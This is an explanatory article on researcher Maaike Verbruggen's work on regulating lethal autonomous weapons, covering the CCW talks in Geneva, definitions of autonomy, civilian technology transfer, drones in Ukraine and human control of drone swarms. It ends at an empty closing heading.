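# Maaike Verbruggen on regulating lethal autonomous weapons and keeping humans in control

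## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and Verbruggen's part in the debate

Maaike Verbruggen is a Dutch researcher on military technology and arms control. Between 2017 and 2021 she published studies and articles on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and engage targets without human intervention, and on how states could regulate them. Her best-known work on the subject is a 2017 survey of autonomy in existing weapons, written with Vincent Boulanin at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). She later wrote about the technology's civilian origins, human control over drone swarms and the choices open to diplomats.

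Those diplomats meet mostly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). When the SIPRI survey appeared, they had been discussing LAWS for more than three years without agreeing on a definition, and they still have not agreed on one.

### Weapons that pick their own targets

Verbruggen wrote *Where to draw the line?*, an introduction to the subject, for the Dutch United Nations association in December 2020. It uses the example of an army that hides a mobile missile launcher, drives it into the open for a few minutes to fire, and hides it again. By the time an operator has spotted the launcher and somebody has ordered a strike, it has probably gone. A munition already in the air, with a sensor tuned to the launcher's radar signature, strikes as soon as it detects the signal. People choose the kind of target and decide to launch the munition, but nobody decides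 to hit that particular launcher at that place and time.

Her other examples were missiles that scan for ships with a particular three-dimensional silhouette, and munitions that use cameras to distinguish a tank from a house. In an interview with Radboud University, Guangyu Qiao-Franco, who studies international efforts to regulate these weapons, described a similar munition that tracks down a target, circles it and decides when to strike. Such warfare was still mostly in the future when she began her research in 2019, but by the time of the interview it was happening in Ukraine and Gaza.

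Autonomous weapons appeal to militaries because they can be very precise, react faster than a person, and keep working where an enemy blocks the radio signals an operator would need to order a strike. These advantages don't require robots that replace soldiers entirely or seize control from them, and Verbruggen set both ideas aside at the start of her article. She wrote that the real subject is much vaguer, which makes it harder to settle.

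Much of the argument in Geneva concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and especially three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take all feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. In the case of the hidden launcher, the munition may do well on distinction if only launchers emit that radar signal. It would have more trouble with proportionality, because a radar sensor does not register a bus full of people that has stopped alongside.

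In 2020, Verbruggen allowed that machines could in theory come to identify targets more accurately than people do. But she denied that a weapon can assess whether an attack is legal, because telling civilian from military targets depends so heavily on context. The two claims are compatible because recognising an object and judging an attack are different tasks. The legal implications are less clear, and she left open whether certain types of weapon should be illegal or only certain uses of them.

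Besides her legal concerns, she had ethical and political ones. She saw ethical arguments on both sides. Governments owe protection to the soldiers they send into battle, so there is a moral case for weapons that keep soldiers out of danger. But it may be undignified to die by a machine's decision, and soldiers who hand such decisions over may feel less responsible for the result. It is also unclear whether it would be fair to hold them accountable for what the weapon did on its own. She suggested that casualties are arguably the main political drawback of war for Western governments, and that weapons which promise fewer of them might make war easier to start. Rivalry between the United States and China could push both to field systems before engineers had solved the technical problems.

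Her last worry was safety. She wrote that AI was "still quite stupid", and that it missed context and made many mistakes, especially where the world did not resemble its training data. She was describing the AI of 2020, and this is the part of her case that later progress can most easily weaken. Better software would not obviously remove the other danger she pointed out, which is that modern weapons are tightly connected to one another and can interact in unexpected ways, so one accident could have serious consequences.

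### A treaty that runs on consensus

The CCW dates from 1980 and covers weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The main convention contains general provisions, such as how states join and how they amend the text. The prohibitions and restrictions are in separate protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by war. States can add protocols for new weapons.

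This appealed to anyone who wanted rules on LAWS, because they would not have to start a treaty from nothing. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers also offered a precedent, since states had agreed to it before armies brought such lasers into regular use. The analogy is limited, though, because a laser designed to blind people is a fairly distinct object with a single purpose, while autonomy is a feature that many weapons can have, often in one mode and not in another.

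The CCW decides by consensus, so any state party can block a proposal by objecting. The parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which all have advanced arms industries and good reasons to keep their options open. The argument for the rule is that any protocol that passed would have the support of the main military powers, while a ban signed only by unarmed states would not restrain much. In 2020, Verbruggen named consensus as one practical reason for slow progress. The other was that the convention was in "dire financial straits" and could pay for few meetings.

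### From the Human Rights Council to a formal group, 2013–2017

The United Nations first took up autonomous weapons as a human rights question. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council in which he asked states to suspend the development and use of what he called lethal autonomous robotics until they had agreed on a framework. A month earlier a coalition of non-governmental organisations had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London.

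States soon moved the discussion to an arms control setting. In November 2013 the parties to the CCW accepted a French proposal for an informal meeting of experts, which took place in May 2014. Further meetings followed in spring 2015 and spring 2016. Officials, lawyers, engineers and campaigners gave presentations and argued over definitions, but they had no mandate to negotiate.

In December 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is open to every state in the convention, though its name suggests a small technical panel, and it too works by consensus. Its first session, planned for August 2017, did not take place because states had not paid their contributions. The group first met that November, for a week, under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. The SIPRI survey by Boulanin and Verbruggen came out in the same month.

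The new group gave the talks a firmer standing but changed their purpose little. Three years later, Verbruggen still described them as an effort to help countries understand the problem, not yet as formal negotiations on an outcome. Some positions later moved closer together. According to PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), 55 states at a CCW meeting in 2023 backed a framework that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

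### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a small British organisation that works on weapons and the harm they do, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. The phrase grew out of the group's criticism of British policy. The British government had said that humans would always control its weapons, and Article 36 wanted to know what those humans would be doing.

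Its reasoning started from two cases that it expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts it, without really understanding what is going on. The person in the second case hardly makes a decision, so acceptable use of force has to involve more than a human presence, and the word "meaningful" described that further requirement. Verbruggen later made a similar observation about the second case, that people often trust a machine's recommendation uncritically.

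In 2016 Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out what human control would require. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the outcome they want, how the system works and the place where they will use it. They should be able to exercise judgement in time and step in if necessary, and somebody should be accountable afterwards.

The phrase was clever diplomacy because the talks kept getting stuck on what counts as an autonomous weapon. It allowed states to set that question aside and ask what people must do whenever they use force. States might agree on such a duty even if they could not agree on which weapons to ban. The United States preferred its own, looser standard. A 2012 Pentagon directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

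The drawback is that the meaning of "meaningful human control" depends on how a state interprets "meaningful". A state that supports it may mean that a person must approve every strike, or only that an officer set the search area that morning. Verbruggen asked in 2020 whether the phrase would require people to make every decision and keep full control at all times, and pointed out that nobody asks this of many weapons already in service. She had by then criticised the concept at more length in her work on drone swarms.

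### The camps when she began to publish

By the end of the GGE's first session in November 2017, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 22 states in favour of a ban. Pakistan had been the first, in 2013, and the others included Brazil, Egypt, Cuba and the Holy See. These states and the campaigners held that no machine should decide to kill, however accurate it became, and that states had to act before armies depended on the technology. Few of the 22 had much prospect of building the most advanced systems themselves, which helps explain why they did not persuade the states that could, though it does not make their position wrong.

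The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Israel saw no need for new law. They argued that IHL already applies to every weapon and that legal reviews exist to identify weapons that cannot comply with it. They also argued that a ban would be premature when nobody could define what was being banned, and that it might rule out systems that spare civilians by hitting targets more accurately. Their case depends largely on whether states actually carry out legal reviews, and Verbruggen reported in 2020 that only about 20 countries were known to have procedures for them.

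Many governments took a middle position. In 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration that would publicly commit states to human control without a treaty and might lead to a code of conduct. The Netherlands accepted the idea of meaningful human control but did not want a moratorium. Verbruggen gave a sympathetic account of such positions in 2020. In her account, many countries were uneasy about LAWS but unwilling to rule them out in case the technology turned out to be critical. They were also undecided, because institutions within the same government disagreed and had to weigh cooperation with NATO allies against the well-being of soldiers and the rule of law. If she was right, part of the deadlock in Geneva came from indecision within governments, and a better-drafted proposal would not have been enough to end it.

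### Verbruggen's career and the public record

Verbruggen studied history and sociology at Radboud University in Nijmegen and took a master's degree in peace and conflict studies in Oslo. According to her SIPRI profile, she then interned in the institute's programme on dual-use and arms trade control, at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, and in the Dutch foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation, arms control and export controls. She joined SIPRI's staff as a research assistant in 2016 and worked there on autonomous weapons and drones until 2017.

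In November 2017, the month of the survey and the first GGE session, she moved to the Institute for European Studies at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), according to the Flemish research database researchportal.be. Her doctoral project there was about military innovation. An early entry in Women Also Know Stuff, a directory of women in political science, lists her topic as innovation in autonomy, with drones, biotechnology and human enhancement as side interests. The topic later became innovation in AI, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the thesis as a study of what drives and obstructs such innovation.

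That topic sets her somewhat apart from the lawyers and ethicists who filled much of the debate and tended to ask what a weapon is permitted to do. Someone who studies military innovation also asks why armed forces would want the weapon, whether they can make it work and who builds it for them. Maaike Verbruggen's profile at VUB's Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS) lists among her research questions how states try to keep control of defence innovation when transnational civilian companies lead it. It also mentions an interest in how different arms control regimes cope with changes in science, a subject much broader than LAWS.

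Most of Verbruggen's known writing appeared within a few years. Her article on civilian innovation and LAWS came out in 2019. VUB lists three pieces from April and May 2020: a primer on swarms, a chapter on AI in military transformation for a SIPRI volume on nuclear risk in South Asia, and an essay on AI and military procurement. *Where to draw the line?* followed in December 2020, and an essay on drone swarms in February 2021. She also wrote commentaries for the website Beyond the Horizon in December 2019 and March 2021.

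Verbruggen's latest known publication on the subject is a chapter on how to test and verify AI in weapon systems, which appeared in a book in October 2022. There is no known statement from her on how to regulate LAWS after 2021. Others have continued to use her earlier work. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 paper, refers readers to the 2017 survey for the current state of efforts to bring AI into weapons, although the survey was by then six years old.

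It is unclear whether she finished her doctorate. Her undated CSDS profile still listed her as a PhD researcher in August 2026, but universities often leave such profiles up for years. Researchportal.be lists her membership of the political science department as ending in September 2022 and her last membership of the Brussels School of Governance as ending in December 2023. Two other affiliations were still open in April 2024, but this is weak evidence because one of them is with the Institute for European Studies, where an earlier membership had ended in January 2021. There is no public record of a completed degree or a later employer. Her published views on regulation may not be her current ones, since she may have changed her mind or lost interest in the subject since 2021.

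## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and where the technology comes from, 2017–2020

When the GGE first met in November 2017, delegates still had no good picture of the autonomous weapons that armies already owned. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) tried to provide one in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Their main finding was that for decades armies had used weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves, which was awkward for a debate about future weapons.

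### What the survey counted

The researchers built a dataset of military systems with at least one autonomous function, in service or under development in twelve large arms-producing countries. They used open sources such as industry guides, company websites, press reports, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of the information, because details were often scarce and some sources were probably biased.

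By April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems: 175 armed, 195 unarmed and 11 unclear. It was a sample and left out guided missiles and torpedoes, which would have needed a separate study. The figures therefore show what kinds of autonomy existed, but not how common each kind was in the world's arsenals.

Autonomy was most often used for movement. In 277 systems it helped the machine steer itself, often just by following coordinates that an operator had entered. Targeting was the second most common use, found in at least 154 systems. Fifty of those helped find or track targets but left the decision to fire to a person, and 49 could attack without one. The researchers could not tell which group another 31 belonged to. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed, that passed information about targets to somebody else.

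Most of the 49 were defensive. Air-defence systems shoot down missiles, rockets and aircraft, and at least 89 countries had automatic ones. Active protection systems protect tanks by firing at incoming rockets before they hit. All 17 models in the survey worked without human approval, because there is no time to ask for it. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models of robotic sentry gun, which watch borders and bases. These came from Israel and South Korea and were the only weapons whose recognition software looked for people.

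The only offensive category was loitering weapons, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Operators control most of them remotely. Four models, all Israeli, could find and attack targets without help after launch, and one could stay in the air for nine hours. People still set the area, flying time and type of target beforehand.

Even this count depended on what the researchers chose to include. They called loitering weapons the only offensive type known to find and attack its own targets, but they also described the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile already in service that flies to an assigned area, searches it for armoured vehicles and attacks what it finds. The dataset excluded Brimstone because it is a guided munition, and the researchers thought it debatable whether guided munitions are autonomous weapons.

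The software in these weapons was old and simple. Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s and compares sensor data with a library of stored signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine. It works well in good weather against a plain background, and much worse otherwise. The sentry guns could detect a person but not determine whether that person was a soldier. Machine learning, in which software learns from examples, was still experimental in weapons because engineers could not predict how it would perform on unfamiliar data.

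### Why the line is hard to draw

At least three kinds of definition of an autonomous weapon were in use in 2017. The American definition was based on human involvement and counted a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The British definition was based on sophistication and covered only machines that understand higher-level intent and can choose their own course of action. The International Committee of the Red Cross based its definition on the tasks a weapon performs and included any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

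Boulanin and Verbruggen thought it imprecise, and perhaps meaningless, to call a whole weapon autonomous. A drone may navigate without help and still need a person's approval to fire. Autonomous navigation raises few legal or ethical problems, while autonomous targeting raises many, so it is more useful to ask which functions are autonomous. Verbruggen repeated the argument in 2020 and stressed that autonomy can change from one use to the next, because it depends on how much people do to carry out a particular function.

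DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, to do everything by itself, including shooting. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added two modes with more human control. According to DODAAM, every customer in 2017 used the strictest mode, which requires an operator to enter a password and then give the order to fire. The weapon could still work without an operator if somebody changed the setting.

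The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, has a similar choice of modes. The radar detects an object, and the computers track it, assess whether it is a threat and rank it against any other threats. In one mode, an operator must approve the launch. The fully automatic mode is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. In that mode, the system fires within limits people have set, while an operator watches and can stop it.

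Aegis is not an autonomous weapon in either mode under the British definition, but under the American one it is autonomous in automatic mode. It is arguably autonomous in the other mode too, since that definition covers any weapon that *can* attack without further intervention. A crew can switch modes mid-mission, so a treaty classifying the ship's equipment would have to specify when during a mission to classify it.

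Human approval does not guarantee a better result either. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and already convinced that they faced an attacking fighter, decided to fire. A rule that only required a person to approve each attack would not have prevented this.

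States also disagree about which uses matter. Verbruggen asked in 2020 whether autonomous targeting is less of a problem in air defence than in torpedoes. She also asked whether the concern should begin only when a machine makes the final decision to attack, or earlier, when it selects a target for a person to approve. Diplomats had not settled whether they were discussing futuristic weapons, weapons under development or weapons already in use.

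### What this does to a ban

A ban on every weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention would cover automatic air defence in at least 89 countries, along with the systems that protect tanks from rockets. Few governments would give these up, and it is hard to see why they should, since a warship that has to wait for approval may not stop a missile in time.

The British definition has the opposite problem. No weapon in the survey came close to understanding higher-level intent, so a government could sign a ban on weapons that do and keep all its existing ones. It could also keep improving them for years while claiming that none yet met the definition.

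States could adopt a broad ban with exemptions. An exemption for weapons that only fire at incoming missiles and rockets would cover most of the 49 systems. States would still have to decide whether to exempt Brimstone and the Israeli loitering weapons, which attack military equipment but may fly over places where civilians live. They would also have to deal with weapons like the Super aEgis II, which an army could own legally and then switch to a banned mode. Verbruggen warned in 2020 that there was no good way yet to verify software, so other states would struggle to detect the switch.

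A ban is still possible, because people can agree about clear cases without agreeing about every borderline one. A sentry gun that shoots at any human it detects is a fairly clear case. But the definition can't be left for lawyers to settle at the end, because it determines who would have to give up which weapons.

Boulanin and Verbruggen ended the survey with eight recommendations to the GGE, several of which were meant to get around this problem. They advised delegates to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of LAWS as a category, and to ask how autonomy changes human control instead of when a weapon becomes fully autonomous. Others have since argued that human control is also easier to negotiate than a definition. Boulanin and Verbruggen also wanted the group to learn how machine learning works, and to look beyond targeting at functions such as coordination between machines.

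They also suggested working through real cases, starting with loitering weapons. Most states and campaigners would probably accept the existing systems as armies were using them in 2017. Delegates could ask why, and then ask which changes, such as to the place, the length of the flight or the role of the operator, would make them object. This seems the most useful of the recommendations, because it starts from judgements that people already share. It doesn't help campaigners much, though, because the more carefully diplomats separate functions, modes and circumstances, the harder it is to identify a single object to ban.

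### Civilian technology as an argument for and against a ban

Autonomy is also hard to regulate because much of the technology comes from civilian companies. Boulanin and Verbruggen cited an estimate by the research firm Capital Alpha Partners that five of the largest American defence contractors had combined research and development budgets of about $4 billion, less than half what a company such as Microsoft or Toyota spent in a year. They also found that nearly all the hardware for an autonomous robot was commercially available, and considered the risk that terrorists would build cheap autonomous weapons "very real". But they expected defence companies to remain essential, since armies can rarely use a commercial product without modifying it.

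SIPRI's *Mapping the Innovation Ecosystem Driving the Advance of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016) reported that several delegations in Geneva worried about how a new protocol would affect innovation, particularly civilian innovation. The 2017 survey recommended leaving basic research alone and concentrating any monitoring on late development, when engineers adapt a general technology to a particular purpose, because civilian and military projects usually separate at that stage.

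In *The Role of Civilian Innovation in the Development of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verbruggen (2019) drew on research about technology transfer to argue against the assumption behind these worries, that civilian technology passes easily into weapons. People on both sides of the debate about a ban made this assumption. Some said that states must ban LAWS urgently, since commercial progress would soon put them within everybody's reach. Others said that a ban was impractical, since nobody can prohibit technology that is also in cars and phones.

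She argued partly that the two industries have different business practices and that their people have few social ties to each other. A way of innovating that works in a software company may not work in a defence ministry. Utrecht University's summary of the article adds that many companies found government orders too small to justify dealing with military bureaucracy.

Many civilian engineers also refused to work with the military. The best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's management was willing to take part, but thousands of its employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract.

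Her other arguments were technical. Armies must adapt civilian products to military standards, and some military uses have no civilian equivalent. Engineers cannot just rename a few variables in a finished program and, as she put it, "add a machine gun to it". They need training data from wars, which are unpredictable and hard to record. Unlike a self-driving car, which can rely on a detailed map of the streets, a military vehicle has to cope with enemies who try to deceive it.

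Verbruggen did not think the obstacles were the same everywhere. In Israel, conscription means that about 90 per cent of technology workers are veterans, so the military and the technology industry understand each other and cooperate fairly easily. In China, the line between public and private companies is blurred. Most research had dealt with the United States, so the obstacles she described may be partly specific to that country.

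She concluded that civilian progress does not automatically lead to a rapid spread of LAWS, and that "effective governance is thus within reach". This weakens both of the arguments she started from. If transfer is slow, states have more time than the advocates of an urgent ban feared. And if armies must do a lot of specifically military work before they have a weapon, states can regulate that work without restricting civilian research. But governments must also want to regulate, and her reasons have little bearing on whether they do.

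### The warning against fielding AI too early

In *AI & Military Procurement*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, Verbruggen (2020) turned from whether armies could get civilian AI to whether they should buy it yet. She wrote that AI did well at narrow tasks with clear answers, such as recognising images, worse at tasks where people disagree about the right answer, such as detecting hate speech, and worst at predicting what people will do.

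She was most concerned about products that only seem to work. Soldiers who trust a faulty system may pay less attention and miss a threat. A program may also measure the wrong thing. For example, one civilian recruitment tool treated being named Jared and having played lacrosse as signs of a good employee. And if software evaluates soldiers, they may learn to get good ratings instead of doing their jobs well.

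Most of her examples were about recruitment, border control and staff monitoring, so they apply only indirectly to weapons. But they fit her view that a machine may learn to recognise a tank and still be unable to judge whether an attack is legal.

She argued that armies might buy such products too early anyway because of media hype, fear of falling behind rivals and Silicon Valley's habit of promising more than it can deliver. She advised them to start from a specific problem, hire people who understand AI and invest in better ways to test autonomous systems. Her evidence that the public expected too much has aged badly. She cited a survey in which machine-learning experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, but progress since then has been far faster than that forecast implied.

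### What the war in Ukraine has changed

In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was using a new attack drone, the V2U, in the Sumy region. According to the OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), the drone searches for and selects targets autonomously, using computer vision and a Jetson Orin chip from the American company Nvidia. Calibre Defence, a defence news site, reported that the chip sits inside a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203. Jetson computers are small, fairly cheap and powerful enough to analyse images on board. Western companies such as Helsing and Skydio use them too.

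In July 2026 a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026). León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the international law institute, wants companies that develop such weapons to be liable for the harm they do. It is less clear how this would apply to the maker of a general-purpose chip.

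These drones support the 2017 survey's view that hardware is not a major barrier. In her 2019 article, Verbruggen wrote that transferring commercial technology to weapons was harder than people assumed. The drones are weaker evidence against that claim, since someone still had to write the targeting software and make it work in a war. How well it works is uncertain, because the account of the V2U comes from Russia's enemy. Still, six years after her article, a country at war had managed to adapt a commercial computer for a weapon that reportedly chooses its own targets.

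Ukraine's experience is a more serious challenge to her argument. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Ukraine began with imported systems, including repurposed commercial products, and then moved to domestic production, still mostly with foreign components. Russian jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots, so Ukraine uses AI to let drones carry out part of an attack autonomously. Since 2023 a state programme called Brave1 has connected soldiers, companies and investors. Military units can buy more than 1,000 products directly from its online marketplace.

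The obstacles she listed in 2019 look much smaller under these conditions. Soldiers and engineers share an urgent purpose, and a unit can buy a drone without years of bureaucracy. Ukraine resembles Israel in this respect, and she had already treated Israel as different, so Ukraine's case is consistent with her theory. Her conclusion looks weaker, because other countries now copy Ukraine. The American Replicator initiative of 2023, which Ukraine's cheap drones inspired, aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years.

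Companies have also become keener on military work. Goussac and Boulanin report that Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology firms, began forming a consortium in 2024 to compete with traditional contractors, and that technology companies now lobby for faster military purchases. Verbruggen's point about procurement remains more accurate. Britain adopted a new model in 2024 that still allows up to three years for digital programmes and five for equipment, while companies develop AI products in weeks or months.

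Governance looks further away than Verbruggen suggested. Products on Brave1 reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but little is known about how it works. In 2024 Ukraine's digital ministry said it did not intend to regulate military AI, because it needed to innovate quickly. This is understandable for a country under invasion, but it means the obstacle was political and would have remained even if the technology had been as hard to transfer as she thought.

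Her warning about premature deployment has held up better than her account of technology transfer. In 2026 Goussac and Boulanin described the same pressures, including hype, a shortage of skilled staff and fear of losing an arms race. They also explained that better procurement rules cannot fully solve the problem, because engineers still find it hard to prove mathematically that a machine-learning system is reliable, and tests reveal only some of the ways it can fail. Armies must therefore choose between waiting for stronger evidence and accepting a different standard of proof.

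The best evidence about such failures may again come from civilian technology. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen hoped that the makers of self-driving cars would develop methods for testing autonomous systems, and that armies could learn from those methods. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Mary Cummings (2026) expects AI in weapons to have faults similar to those in the cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and hidden defects that appear only in real use. She considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons. She also wants physical test ranges, because simulations alone could miss dangerous failures.

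Cummings nevertheless prefers strict governance and testing to an outright ban, because AI has so many civilian uses. Verbruggen had questioned a similar argument in 2019. Civilian uses are a good reason not to ban the underlying technology, but they do not rule out a ban on particular weapons that armies make from it.

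## Human control and drone swarms, 2019–2021

"Meaningful human control" was popular with diplomats in Geneva because it let them set aside the question of which weapons to ban, but Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, found the concept difficult to work with. She wrote the paper for a European network of think tanks, mainly to warn the EU about the drone swarms whose development it was funding. The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, which makes it hard to define what controlling them involves.

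### One phrase with four meanings

Verbruggen granted that the phrase is intuitive and broadly appealing, but scholars were using it in at least four senses. It could describe a person's position in the decision loop, meaning whether the weapon needs approval to act, acts while somebody watches and can stop it, or acts alone. It could also describe the stages of an attack at which people can step in, a legal mechanism that keeps people responsible for the outcome, or a design principle that preserves their moral responsibility.

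The same weapon can meet one definition of meaningful human control and fail another. Suppose a crew has five seconds to approve a launch that a computer recommends. A person is in the loop, and a log shows whom to hold responsible, but nobody designed the system to give the crew time to think. So two diplomats could both support meaningful human control and disagree about whether this weapon has it.

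The same vagueness underlies the question Verbruggen asked in 2020 about weapons already in service. Automatic air defence lacks meaningful control if that term means people make every decision. Anyone who uses a looser definition has to say how much human decision-making is enough, and Verbruggen did not offer a figure or a rule.

In 2019, Verbruggen used the term "human control" to mean how far people influence the outcome of a mission. She included unarmed machines and functions other than firing because a reconnaissance swarm can supply the information behind a deadly strike, or stray over a border and start a crisis. The term avoids the argument over what counts as "meaningful" control, but only because it sets no minimum. It is useful for studying control, but a rule based on it would also need to specify how much control is enough.

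### Why pressing the button is not enough

Verbruggen welcomed one result of the concept's popularity, a growing consensus that control involves more than "pressing the red button". The person who makes the final decision may trust the machine too readily, and may also have lost track of the situation. Supervising a machine is less tiring than steering it but more boring, so attention drifts. If something then goes wrong, the operator needs time to work out what the machine is doing, and may not have it in an emergency.

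Control also depends on choices people make long before an attack. Drawing on the defence analyst Paul Scharre, she compared two American air defence systems. On a warship with Aegis, commanders write rules for each mission limiting how the system may behave, and a person has to insert a physical key before it can fire. The crew of a ground-based Patriot missile battery chooses between modes that engineers programmed in advance. People operate both systems, but Aegis carries out more of the commander's intentions and Patriot more of its designers'.

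Later research supports her on this point. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, studied air defence, loitering munitions and software that helps commanders choose targets. People still authorise attacks in all three, but the systems' complexity and speed reduce the quality of human control. Air defence crews have too little to do for long periods and then a few seconds to decide. Bode found that such problems contributed to several disasters, including the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020.

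Bode's findings also complicate Verbruggen's question about existing weapons. Bode argues that armies have been setting the standard of acceptable control through what they do, with little public discussion. If so, the fact that nobody demands full control over existing air defence is weak evidence that less control is prudent, because people may just have got used to having less.

### A norm that states could negotiate

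In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini made a general case for meaningful human control. Their argument works as a reply to Verbruggen, though they did not write it as one. They admitted that even the concept's supporters disagree about its content, but thought a certain ambiguity was constructive because it gives governments with different positions a common language. They also thought it would be easier to negotiate how much control people ought to have, which is a question about norms, than to define an autonomous weapon, which had proved "recalcitrant".

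They then tried to supply the missing content by proposing three roles for people. Somebody must be able to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, somebody must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and decisions over life and death must be made by a moral agent, which a machine is not. These roles overlap with the meanings on Verbruggen's list, so the meanings may be parts of one requirement rather than rival definitions.

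Amoroso and Tamburrini also rejected a single standard for all weapons. They proposed a high level of control by default, with exceptions that states would agree on for particular weapons and uses. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, could then keep its automatic functions. Their proposal is a fairly good answer to the question Verbruggen had asked in 2020. Amoroso and Tamburrini were more critical of the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control while planning an attack, since civilians may arrive after the planning ends.

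Their proposal shows that the concept can have a definite meaning, but not that states would accept it. Governments with advanced weapons would have to agree to a strict default before knowing which exceptions they could get, and other states could block each exception. The proposal also requires that a person who notices a problem can act on it in time, which Verbruggen doubted would be possible with swarms.

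### How the drones coordinate

Verbruggen defined a swarm as a way of organising machines, not a type of machine. The units communicate, coordinate and pursue a common goal, and the operator steers all or part of the group instead of each unit. Drones that attack at the same time without coordinating are at most a "proto-swarm". Armies like the idea because the units could be cheap, and if the enemy shoots one down, another can take over its task.

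She described four command structures:

- **Centralised control:** one leader commands every unit.
- **Hierarchical coordination:** tasks pass down through several layers.
- **Consensus:** the units settle who does what among themselves, for instance by voting or by bidding for tasks in an auction.
- **Emergent coordination:** each unit reacts to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock, and the behaviour of the group results from these reactions.

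Centralised swarms are easier to plan for, but they distribute commands slowly and depend on their leader. Decentralised swarms need less bandwidth and have no single point of failure, but their units act on local information and the group is less predictable. The swarms that cope best with jamming are therefore the hardest to control. Many roboticists would not call a centralised group a swarm, but Verbruggen included such groups because policy discussions usually do.

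### Steering a group

An operator can influence a swarm in four ways. The simplest is to switch between packages of programmed behaviour, which the US Naval Postgraduate School called playbooks. Verbruggen expected this to be the usual method in battle. An operator can also change a setting, such as the distance between units, but the results are so hard to predict that engineers mostly do this during development. If the connection is fast enough, the operator can take over one unit and let the others respond to it. Or the operator can change the environment the units perceive, for example with a virtual scent that marks an area as searched, or a simulated predator that drives them away.

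Most of these methods are indirect because no physical object corresponds to the swarm as a whole, so nothing can receive an order such as "surround the ship". The operator has to change what individual units do and hope that their interactions produce the intended result. Playbooks hide this difficulty but don't remove it, because programmers create them through long trial and error. Like a Patriot crew, an operator who uses a playbook chooses from options that somebody else wrote.

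To choose well, the operator has to know what state the swarm is in, which quickly becomes difficult as the swarm grows. If each drone can be searching, attacking or returning, three drones have 27 possible combinations of states, and 25 drones have about 847 billion. The operator only needs to recognise the combinations that matter, but experiments cited by Verbruggen found that people struggle to do so, partly because a swarm's appearance is a poor guide to its performance.

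Bandwidth limits what the operator can learn. Live updates from every drone require a lot of it, and sending the information through a leader takes time. The operator may therefore see outdated information and give outdated commands based on it.

### A command that arrives late

Suppose six drones split up to pass a hill, three on each side. They can communicate with one another within 250 metres. The operator notices the split when the nearest drones of the two halves are 200 metres apart, and orders every drone to regroup by flying to the middle of the group it is in contact with. If the order arrived immediately, all six would meet at one point.

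The order arrives 20 seconds later. By now the gap is 300 metres and the halves have lost contact, so each half gathers around its own middle. If each half was spread over 200 metres, the drone nearest the gap flies 100 metres away from it, and the gap grows to 500 metres. The operator sees that the gap has grown and repeats the order, which only keeps the two clusters where they are. If the operator had done nothing, the drones would have passed the hill and regained contact.

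Leaving a swarm alone can work better than commanding it, which researchers call "neglect benevolence". Verbruggen pointed out that this is counterintuitive, because an operator who sees something going wrong wants to intervene, and the law expects people to intervene when civilians are in danger. She concluded that swarms may be unsuitable where decisions are urgent or control has to be constant, as in many military uses.

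### Behaviour that nobody programmed

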